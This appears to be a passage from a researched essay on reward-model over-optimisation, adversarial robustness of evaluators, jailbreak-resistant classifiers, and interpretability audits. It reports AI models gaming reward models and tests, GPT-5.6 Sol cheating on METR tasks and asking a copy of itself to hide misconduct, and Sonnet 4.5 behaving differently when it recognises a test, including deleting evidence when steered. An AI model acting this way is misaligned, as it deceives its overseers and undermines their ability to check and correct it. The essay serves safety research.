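The starting policy's quality is set to zero. The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty, which is also written β.) The reinforcement-learning curve cannot be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope would be infinite, but the best-of-n curve passed a fairly demanding test. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000.

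### A worked example

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, which do not come from the experiment, the best-of-n curve becomes d(1 − 0.25d). It peaks at d = 2, where its slope, 1 − 0.5d, is zero and true quality is 1. At d = 4, true quality is back to zero, so selection has produced no net improvement, although the proxy score would have risen greatly. Halving β to 0.125 moves the peak to d = 4 and doubles its height to 2.

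| Distance d | Answers to choose from (n) | True quality, β = 0.25 | True quality, β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.875 |
| 4 | about 24 million | 0 | 2 |

Reaching the new peak would take 24 million answers to one question (second column, calculated from the KL formula), and nobody will generate that many. The realistic benefit of a lower β is at d = 2, where choosing from the same 150 answers gives a true quality of 1.5 instead of 1.

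Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from its starting point, since each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Its curve peaks at a distance of d = e^(α/β − 1). Because the ratio α/β is in the exponent, raising it from 4 to 5 multiplies that distance by about 2.7. Small improvements in the evaluator would therefore be very valuable, but only if the curve holds far beyond the distances that anyone has measured.

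Gao and colleagues offer some support for the idea that robustness research can lower β. If a proxy's errors were only well-behaved random noise, true quality would rise more slowly than the score but would never fall. With noise that had a third of the variance of true quality, for example, three quarters of any gain in score would be real. Because the gold score did fall, they attribute most of β to another cause, the proxy's failures on answers unlike those in its training data. Longer answers may always have been better in that data, so the proxy learns to reward length without limit, and the policy eventually writes answers that are much too long. They also found that β fell smoothly as the proxies grew larger, which they describe as an improvement in robustness.

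Treating β as something that robustness work lowers is still an interpretation. In the experiment, β fell because the researchers used bigger reward models, and over-optimisation also eased when they used more data. A developer could do both without hiring robustness specialists. Some evidence suggests that specialists could help as well. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that reward models trained on examples designed to fool them were harder to hack and produced better policies. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that policies trained with hardened reward models stayed closer to where they started, and an AI judge preferred their answers to the original model's. Neither result is an estimate of β, and the 2026 paper found no significant difference in preference between medium and high levels of hardening.

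Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, and that the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. The more capable policy did not seem to find the proxy's flaws sooner, which counts against the more alarming versions of the argument. But they tested only two sizes, so this is suggestive at best.

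The experiment also leaves out two of the things people worry about most. None of the policies was capable enough to manipulate its evaluator on purpose, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may no longer hold once policies are. The gold model was also correct by definition, whereas people sometimes prefer answers that only look good. Gao, writing as leogao in *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, said this gap between human labels and human intent plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of specifying what we want from AI.

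### FAR.AI's case that the problem is general

In March 2023 FAR.AI's researchers extended the argument from reward models to almost every alignment method then under discussion. Most methods use helper systems to train or check the main system. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, they argued that the danger to a helper depends on two things. One is the main system's ability to exploit it, which grows with the computing power available and with what the main system knows about the helper. The other is the incentive to exploit it, which is strongest when the helper's verdict is itself the training signal. They rated five families of methods:

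| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a learned reward model, including RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate and recursive reward modelling | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
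| Auditing and transparency tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

In scalable oversight, AI assistance protects people from outputs that would have fooled them alone, but not from outputs that also fool the assistant. FAR.AI therefore put debate and recursive reward modelling in the same risk category as the plain RLHF they are meant to improve on.

Imitation is safer because the model gets no reward for finding its evaluator's mistakes. It only has to match what people did, and the worst likely outcome is that it fits the examples too closely. However, this limits its performance to roughly human level. Iterated distillation and amplification is meant to overcome this limit. A model that imitates a person breaks a hard question into parts, hands them to copies of itself, and combines their answers. Developers then train a new model to imitate the whole team. The model has unusually good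 information about its own weaknesses, so it is well placed to exploit its copies, but it has a strong incentive to avoid questions that would make them fail.

Auditing tools seem fairly safe because a model receives no reward for fooling them, but they still face some selection pressure. A developer who has spent a fortune on a model will probably respond to a failed audit by adjusting the training and running the audit again, rather than discarding the model. Enough rounds of this will select for models that pass, whether or not they are aligned. Anthropic used test results in this way when it added training data to stop its models blackmailing people, though a single targeted fix exerts much less pressure than millions of reinforcement-learning steps.

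FAR.AI also gave subjective odds on when adversarial robustness would be "solved", relative to the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy:

- before transformative AI: 20%
- after it: 45%
- never: 35%

The bar for "solved" was deliberately low. It required only that nobody could exploit the systems in practice to cause a catastrophe, so an AI system that attackers could trick into giving up 10% more in a trade would still pass. The 20% rests on the chance of a sudden insight, or of steady progress as systems become generally more competent. The 45% reflects the money that would go into the problem once a large part of the economy ran on vulnerable AI, along with AI systems that could do some of the research. FAR.AI compared this to cryptography, where codebreakers kept winning for a long time until cipher designers pulled ahead. The 35% assumes that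 attacks will keep improving as fast as defences, as they have so far.

These figures imply an 80% chance that the helpers used to align the first transformative systems will be exploitable, since a solution that arrives after those systems would be too late. The exact number deserves little weight, because it reflects the judgement of a small group in early 2023 and rests partly on attacks against Go programs, which are very different from reward models. The ratings in the table reflect the same group's judgement, but they are more useful because the table gives a reason for each one that readers can check.

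### Can fresh human labels keep up?

The best reply came from a reader in the discussion of FAR.AI's essay, who argued that a reward model only has to be right about the outputs the current policy is likely to produce, not every possible output. If the policy learns to produce confident nonsense because the reward model overrates it, that nonsense will turn up in the next batch that people label. They will mark it down, and the next reward model will learn to score it lower. Each batch of labels allows a bit more safe optimisation. A fragile reward model then just needs more labels, and larger models seem to need fewer of them for the same result.

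Gao and colleagues had already worked out what their curve implies about this. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same throughout, final quality is

d(α − β log d + β log k).

The last term is the benefit of fresh labels. It grows with the logarithm of k, so going from four rounds to eight helps only as much as going from one to two. It offsets the losses that β describes, but not those from random noise in the scores. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail if the rounds became very short.

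Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the idea directly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They too used a large reward model in place of people. In each of four rounds, this model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new proxy and optimised a small policy against that proxy. In the first round, the policy's true score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at large distances. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones.

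Fresh labels help a great deal, but the gains tailed off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four in every set-up. Results improved steadily when Wolf and colleagues restarted the policy from its original version each round. When they continued from the previous round's policy instead, early over-optimisation was hard to undo, even with a better reward model. Correcting mistakes as they come up may therefore not be enough, because the policy may not fully recover from having been rewarded for them.

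A co-author had answered the reader with a different argument. Fixing exploits one at a time might take exponentially many labels if the reward model does not generalise from the examples people correct. Machine-learning researchers have deliberately trained models on adversarial examples for years, and the models are still vulnerable, so there is little reason to expect RLHF, which does this only by accident, to do better. The co-author also expected the demand for labels to grow. RLHF now mostly brings out abilities that a model picked up from human writing, which takes relatively little training. Teaching a model to do something better than any person can would take far more. People couldn't label new outputs fast enough, and the policy would find the reward model's flaws before they did.

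The reader objected that RLHF was commercially popular and that its need for labels did not seem to be holding anyone back. That was a fair description of 2023, but whether it holds for harder work depends on who supplies the labels. If they come from people who can tell good outputs from bad, Wolf and colleagues' results are fairly encouraging. If people can't, and AI judges supply the labels instead, a new batch may contain the same errors as the last one. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that a model that judges its own outputs may adapt to the same errors as a policy and as an evaluator. More rounds would then make the policy better at exploiting those errors.

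### Can a KL penalty set a safe limit?

The other main defence in the discussion was the KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not change how good the policy was at any given distance, though they cautioned that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. In the worked example, a penalty that stops the policy at d = 2 prevents the fall back to zero, but it cannot raise quality to the 1.5 that a better evaluator would give at the same distance. A developer also has to choose the size of the penalty without seeing the true curve, because the gold score exists only in the laboratory.

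A KL penalty may not guarantee safety. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are in the reward model. Suppose the starting policy gives an absurd answer once in 100,000 tries, and the reward model overrates that answer by 10,000 points. A new policy that gives it once in 1,000 tries, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 10 points. The KL divergence is less than 0.005, so the penalty is tiny. With such "heavy-tailed" errors, a policy can score arbitrarily high while remaining almost identical to the original and no more useful.

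If extreme errors are rare enough ("light-tailed") and unrelated to true quality, loosening the penalty lets true quality grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and both seemed to be light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text that one of the models would overrate. Using the best string they found in 1% of answers would have added about 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03, so a penalty would easily have outweighed that gain. But they doubt that errors are unrelated to quality, and conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does. A developer would have to repeat the check for each new evaluator, especially one that scores long tasks with software tools, where a single exploit might raise the score enormously.

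The reader's suggestion for a third solution was to dispense with the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate network to score its answers, which seems to leave nothing to exploit. The FAR.AI author guessed that DPO would hide the problem instead of removing it, because its inventors derived it from the same objective. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) supports the guess. It tested DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality, and found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results surprisingly well. However, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), which reviews reward hacking across several optimisation methods, finds evidence of shared mechanisms but argues that the experiments are too different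 to support a single universal curve.

### Does it matter if a model fools its evaluator?

The reader doubted that it would be dangerous for models to exploit their evaluators, even if they do. A policy that has learned to score well with a faulty reward model writes worse answers, so customers notice and the developer has a strong commercial reason to fix it. All of this happens early, because even weak models can exploit a reward model. On this view, reward hacking is a quality problem that commercial pressure will fix, and safety researchers should worry more about models that fool the people doing the labelling.

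FAR.AI's essay partly concedes this with the example of a self-driving car whose reward model gives one point for reaching the destination, three for circling the block when it sees certain stickers on road signs, and minus ten for crashing. Exploiting this flaw would only annoy the passenger. An evaluator could have many such flaws and still be good enough to prevent disasters.

But the FAR.AI author feared a worse result than low-quality answers. If training rewards harmful behaviour for a while and the developer then notices and punishes it, the model might drop the behaviour, or it might learn to avoid getting caught. The experiments described here can't distinguish these outcomes, because a gold score measures the quality of answers, not what the model would do if nobody were checking. GPT-6.1 Astra may be a relevant case. If rewards for persistence caused its faults, which is unconfirmed,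 an evaluator's error led the model to overstep its authority, which is more serious than poor work.

The commercial argument works best for flaws that users can see. Users complain about long-winded answers, so developers fix them. But a well-written report that leaves out an inconvenient failure draws no complaints if users never find out. Evaluators are likely to miss the same flaws as users, so the flaws that both groups miss are the most worth looking for.

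### Living with evaluators that can be fooled

FAR.AI's researchers were more excited about fault-tolerant alignment than about adversarial robustness. They compared robustness work to fixing security holes in a program, and fault tolerance to restricting what the program can do if someone breaks in. A secure system needs both, since some core component always has to be trustworthy, but securing a small core is easier than securing everything. In the discussion, the FAR.AI author went further and called robustness a largely intractable problem, though still worth improving at the margin.

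They proposed that developers keep interpretability and testing tools away from the main system, so that it can't query them, and keep the tools' results out of training. They also proposed using several helpers that work in different ways, so that an output that gets past one has a good chance of being flagged by another. Copies of the same kind of helper are less useful, because an exploit for one often works on the rest. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* reports that in earlier work, using groups of reward models slowed reward hacking but did not prevent it.

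FAR.AI also suggested gentler optimisation methods, such as best-of-n, arguing that best-of-n achieves about as much as reinforcement learning while staying closer to the starting policy. This is the weakest of the proposals. Gao and colleagues, whose results it relies on, warn against comparing different methods by KL divergence, the measure of distance from the starting policy. When they compared the two methods by proxy score instead, the results were much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true quality.

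The most promising idea is to rewind the policy whenever the reward model is updated. The developer trains the policy, collects human judgements on the result, and updates the reward model. The policy then returns to its earlier state and repeats that stretch of training with the improved reward model, moving on only when people approve of what it does. Ideally, the final policy would never have been rewarded for the exploits that people discovered. The FAR.AI author acknowledged that this would take many more labels than ordinary RLHF, and suggested using the number of extra labels to measure how serious the lack of robustness is. Two years later, Wolf and colleagues tested a cruder version in which they restarted the policy from the beginning in every round. It was the most reliable approach they tried, but it also limited how far the policy could improve, which a developer racing to release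 a better model may not accept.

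## How robust have models and their evaluators become?

So far, greater capability has helped systems resist attack, but mostly when developers had already trained them to do so. If capability alone made evaluators robust, a laboratory could assign its researchers to other work and lose little, because models grow more capable every few months anyway.

### A decade of image classifiers

Image classifiers have beaten people on ImageNet, a standard test, for about ten years, but they are still easy to fool. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, an OpenAI study, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out that changes too small for a person to see still mislead current classifiers. They quote Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, who said in 2024 that researchers "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

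That is a little harsh, because one defence works up to a point. Adversarial training adjusts a model f to minimise the average, over examples x with correct labels y, of

max over t in T of loss( f(t(x)), y ),

where T is a set of alterations that leave the correct label unchanged. The model therefore trains on the most damaging version of each image. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 project that scaled this up to a model with about a billion parameters and five billion training examples. It labelled 83.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly and 71% of attacked ones, over ten points better than earlier work. But the attacker in that test could change each pixel by less than 2% of its range, so even this model lost 13 points to alterations that hardly anyone would notice.

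Adversarial training also requires the developer to choose in advance which changes to the input to train against. Nobody can list every way of rewording a request to a chatbot, so developers train against the attacks they know and attackers find others. Zaremba and colleagues compare this to whack-a-mole.

### Go programs

Image classifiers may be an unfair test of robustness, since an attacker can alter a huge number of pixels. The board game Go favours the defender more, because a player can only place a stone or pass, and the best programs are far stronger than any human. These programs also learn by playing against themselves, which ought to expose their weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

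Researchers trained an adversary program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. Using less than 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo, the adversary won more than 97% of games against a version playing at superhuman strength. It loses to amateurs, but beats KataGo by luring it into serious blunders. Human experts have learned to do the same to several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

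Letting KataGo look further ahead before each move did not solve the problem. It still lost 72% of games when it examined ten million positions per move, far more than it needs to beat the best professionals. Wang and colleagues had earlier trained an adversary, with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, that exploited a cruder flaw in a version that did not look ahead at all. They blocked that flaw with a hand-written rule, repeated the attack, and found the deeper one.

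KataGo's developer began adding examples of the weakness to its training in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two of their own.

| Defence | Against the original adversary | Against a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the weakness | Never lost | Lost 92% of games to an adversary whose retraining took 8% of the defence's computing |
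| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Rarely lost | Lost 90% of games to an adversary trained with 26% of the defended program's computing |
| A different network architecture | Lost 2.5% of games | Lost 78% of games |

The programs looked ahead by different amounts, so the rows are not directly comparable. Most of the new adversaries exploited variants of the same weakness, one that amateur players easily learn to avoid. KataGo had learned to handle the examples in its training, but not the weakness in general.

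Go programs needed relatively little computing to learn to resist any fixed attack. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. Evaluators face a harder problem, because a policy in training adapts to its reward model, much as the newly trained adversaries adapted to each defence. But the comparison with Go probably overstates the danger, because no KL penalty kept the Go adversaries close to sensible play.

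Looking further ahead helped the defended programs more than it had helped the original KataGo. One new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the nine-round program, won 81% of games when that program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. The original KataGo had gained much less from a far larger increase in the number of positions examined.

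### Scale and reasoning time in language models

Making language models bigger has not reliably made them robust either. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Howe and colleagues, which found that, without defence training, larger models were modestly more robust on most tasks, but not consistently. They also cite a comparison of jailbreak tests in which models trained with more computing power tended to be less robust.

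In their main experiment, Zaremba and colleagues increased inference-time compute, the computing a model uses while answering. They did this by letting OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason in writing before they answer, reason for longer. They also varied the attacker's resources, such as the number of attempts. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

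In the simplest tasks, the model solved a mathematics problem while an attacker who controlled part of the text tried to make it give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. In another task, the model answered factual questions using web pages that contained hostile instructions. For a given amount of effort, the attacker's success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Accuracy on attacked images also improved. Many defences make a model worse at its ordinary work, but longer reasoning generally makes it better, so this robustness is a side effect of research that developers want to do anyway.

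The gains were not always steady. In some of the mathematics tasks, attacks at first succeeded more often as the model reasoned more, probably because it needed some reasoning to carry out the attacker's more complicated requests. The gains were also smaller against human attackers. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. Attacks that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Longer reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts needed, which is useful but probably wouldn't stop a determined attacker.

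An automated attacker seeking information that could be misused succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the task. Much of the information also has harmless uses, and even human evaluators often disagree about whether an answer breaks the rules. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but cannot fix an unclear one.

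If the court analogy holds, longer reasoning will help AI evaluators least on the "hard fuzzy tasks" where Leike reported little progress, which are also the tasks people most need help judging.

Two later studies found further limits to the benefits of extra reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that it adds more robustness to models that are already fairly robust, and that differences in model size did not explain the pattern. Even light training on attacked examples made later reasoning improve robustness more. The Go results fit this well, since looking further ahead protected the defended program much more than the original. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that smaller open models also benefit from reasoning for longer, but that longer reasoning consistently made models less robust if an attacker could see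 it.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has worked on robustness more directly. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built separate models that watch a chatbot's conversations and block dangerous ones, mainly those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained the classifiers in four steps:

1. Researchers write a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for example, but recipes for mustard gas are not.
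2. A language model without training to refuse harmful requests writes example requests across all these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. The researchers have the examples translated, rephrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model invent new attacks.
4. They fine-tune language models to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones, adding a large pool of ordinary material so that the classifiers do not block too much.

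One classifier checks the user's request. Another checks the answer while the chatbot is still writing it, so it has to predict from an unfinished text whether the complete answer will be harmful. Its training minimises

λ · L_text + Σₜ L(y, pₜ).

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate of y after t words or fragments of words. The loss L is large when the classifier is confidently wrong. L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next word, which helps prevent overfitting, and λ sets its weight. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

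Sharma and colleagues focused mainly on "universal" jailbreaks, which work on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. A weapons project has many steps, and someone who needs an AI's help probably needs it with most of them. In their tests, the most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting such an answer for each step of a ten-step project, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%. Real steps are not independent, so this calculation only roughly illustrates why partial success may not be enough.

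In the first test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, for prizes of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. An improved version reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

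The chatbot's own training accounted for little of this protection. On a sample of attempts from the prototype test, training the model to be harmless reduced the share of attacks that succeeded only from about 16% to 14%, while adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The classifiers also became more robust when Sharma and colleagues used larger models or more training data. Scale helped here because the researchers were training specifically for robustness.

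Anthropic then invited the public to attack an improved version for a week in February 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's own summary, reports that the system withstood attacks for five days. By the end, four participants had obtained detailed answers to all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was in some ways easier than a real attack, because an automated grader told participants how they were doing and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

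*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which examines the request and the answer together because further testing had shown that some attacks could get past classifiers that examined them separately. The attacks also damaged the model's abilities. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and 49% under another. To save money, the system screens every conversation with a cheap first stage and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads the chatbot's activations.

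| System | Added computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

An attack counts as a serious weakness if it gets the chatbot to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version of the classifiers uses roughly 1% as much computing as running the chatbot, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

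The saving is impressive, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. If the final version were only as robust as the two-stage system, testers would find an average of 1.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about half the time. Even if it were only as robust as the earlier design, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations wrongly assume that attempts are independent, but the counts are still too small to distinguish the systems clearly.

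Cunningham and colleagues also report in a footnote that experts outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The paid testers had found no jailbreak that got every question answered in comparable detail, so the final version's clean record with similar testers doesn't rule out universal jailbreaks. Still, these systems seem to have reached the point where attacking them takes many resources and defending them takes few. That is a better result than years of work produced for image classifiers or Go programs.

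The classifiers have some advantages over a reward model. Anthropic can write down fairly precisely what they should block, and an attack fails if it leaves the chatbot unable to give useful answers. Most importantly, nobody trains the chatbot to get past them.

### Reward models and AI judges

Adversarial training has had a more modest form for reward models. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* describes a search for answers that a reward model scores above a good ordinary answer but that are probably poor. The search treats an answer as probably poor if a second reward model gives it a very different score. The researchers added about 1,000 pairs to the human preference data, each marking the ordinary answer as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then repeated the search on the new model, and after two rounds the search no longer succeeded.

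This is a stronger test than replaying old attacks because each round searched for new weaknesses. But the same search method produced the training examples and tested the result. Similarly, KataGo's defended programs rarely lost to the adversaries they had trained against, but lost more often to a new one. The test would be more convincing if another team attacked the reward model with its own methods, then trained a policy against it for much longer than usual.

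AI judges have shown a similar gap between ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack, and some of the clearest evidence comes from the Constitutional Classifiers tests. In the prototype test, a language model scored each answer by how much its content overlapped with an unguarded model's answers. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful participants, who were competing for prize money, had mainly exploited this grader rather than the classifiers. For example, very long answers scored well because of their length, although many were much less useful to a criminal than their scores implied.

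The results also depended on how much detail an answer needed to count. When half the detail of an unguarded answer was enough, nine of the 113 submitted reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions. When full detail was required, no report contained answers to more than five. Neither threshold is obviously right, since it is hard to say how much detail makes an answer dangerous.

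In the public demonstration, by contrast, the grader's ordinary mistakes seemed negligible. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic found that rerunning it with corrections would have changed only 0.26% of all outcomes. That would be a good error rate if nobody were trying to fool the grader. It is not directly comparable with the prototype's results because the two tests used different grading procedures.

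AI graders are more reliable when the question is simple. For the web-page task, Zaremba and colleagues used an AI grader only to check whether the model had produced a particular word, and its results matched those of human evaluators every time. On requests for information that could be misused, they attributed part of the attacker's apparent success to a mismatch between the grader and the rules the model was meant to follow, since the grader may have counted some permitted answers as harmful. Grader errors can therefore make a model look less safe than it is, as well as safer.

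### The measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, the same problem disrupted an attempt by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, to estimate the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's leading models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test consists of more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

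The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
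| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer puts the lowest roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting those attempts as failures may underestimate the model, because it might have been able to do the tasks honestly.

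METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other test results and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, and concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. That is probably right, but the time-horizon test added little support for it. The rate of cheating may also partly reflect the wording of the instructions, not just the model.

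METR's test was not part of the model's training, but a scorer that missed such cheating during training would reward it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents behind July's attack on Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

METR found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had detected cheating and attempts to conceal misconduct and told METR about them, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since a model penalized for what it writes there might learn to hide its intentions. OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

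METR says it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer of these faults, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI reported include attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR doesn't think ordinary testing before release can distinguish a well-behaved model from one that has learned to evade monitoring, and says outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

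## What has interpretability added, and where has it fallen short?

Two models can behave identically in a test for different reasons. One might refuse to delete incriminating files because it objects to destroying evidence, while the other refuses because it has noticed that the company in the scenario is fictional. The second model might delete the files if the company were real. Their transcripts could match word for word, so a better judge would not help tell them apart. METR was worried about this limit of ordinary testing.

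Reading a model's internal workings might let an evaluator check whether good behaviour has the right cause, whether the model has recognised a test, and whether it believes what it says. Since 2025 researchers have made some progress on all three, mainly with tools that read or change one concept at a time. They have made much less progress on reverse engineering models, the original goal of mechanistic interpretability.

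### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

In one of the tests Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the model faced 100 "honeypots", invented workplace scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in about 11% of them, and the new model misbehaved in none. But the new model also remarked in more than 80% of its answers that the scenario looked like a test, so the result may have overstated how well it behaves. Anthropic could have excluded those answers and scored the rest, but a model may recognise a test without saying so.

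Apollo Research, an outside organisation, measured low deception rates in the same model, but it too could not rule out that this was partly because the model was aware of being tested, Fortune (2025) reported.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers then examined the model's internals, in what they believed was the first such audit of a leading model before release. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, they began by looking for what had changed during the later stages of training. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the model's middle layer, ran an early version and the final version of the model on the same texts, and listed the features whose activity had grown most. The researchers or another AI model then named these features, partly from the words each one made Sonnet 4.5 more likely to write.

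Several of the features that had grown most on the misbehaviour tests were related to fakery. One responded to fake or suspicious content, another to fictional content, and a third to machine-generated text. On the honeypots, the researchers measured the features only while the model was reading the prompt, so their activity could not have been a by-product of the model's own remarks about tests. Feature activity barely changed on ordinary documents.

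A second comparison used the scores, called logits, that a model gives to each possible next word. The researchers exaggerated the difference between the new model and an older one:

amplified score = new + α(new − old).

Setting α to 0 gives the new model, and setting it to −1 gives the old one. Setting it to 1 goes past the new model by the difference between the old and the new. The amplified model pointed out tests more often and earlier in its answers. In one scenario it did so where the real Sonnet 4.5 had not, which suggests that Sonnet 4.5 already had some tendency to make the remark.

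None of this showed that awareness affected behaviour, so the researchers used steering to test this. They collected 14 directions that might represent awareness of a test. Ten were sparse autoencoder features. Each of the other four was the difference in activations between two prompts, such as one describing an AI in a simulated test conversation and one describing an AI in an ordinary conversation with a user. That difference should represent "this is a test". As the model worked through the honeypots, the researchers subtracted one of these directions from its activations at every point in the text.

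All 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Some also brought misbehaviour back, in 8–9% of cases for the most effective direction and 5% or less for most of the others. Subtracting ten randomly chosen features produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary way probably isn't enough to cause it.

In one honeypot, the model learns that it has been leaking a company's techniques to students and that a compliance scan is about to expose it. A maintenance window would let it delete the evidence without leaving a record. Ordinarily, the model refused to delete the evidence and did not mention a test. When researchers subtracted the testing direction, it finished its routine work and deleted the evidence. Awareness of being tested may therefore have influenced the original refusal, even though the transcript showed no sign of it.

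The size of the effect depended heavily on the test:

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 says it is a test | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Highest misbehaviour, steered | Misbehaviour by Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not stated |

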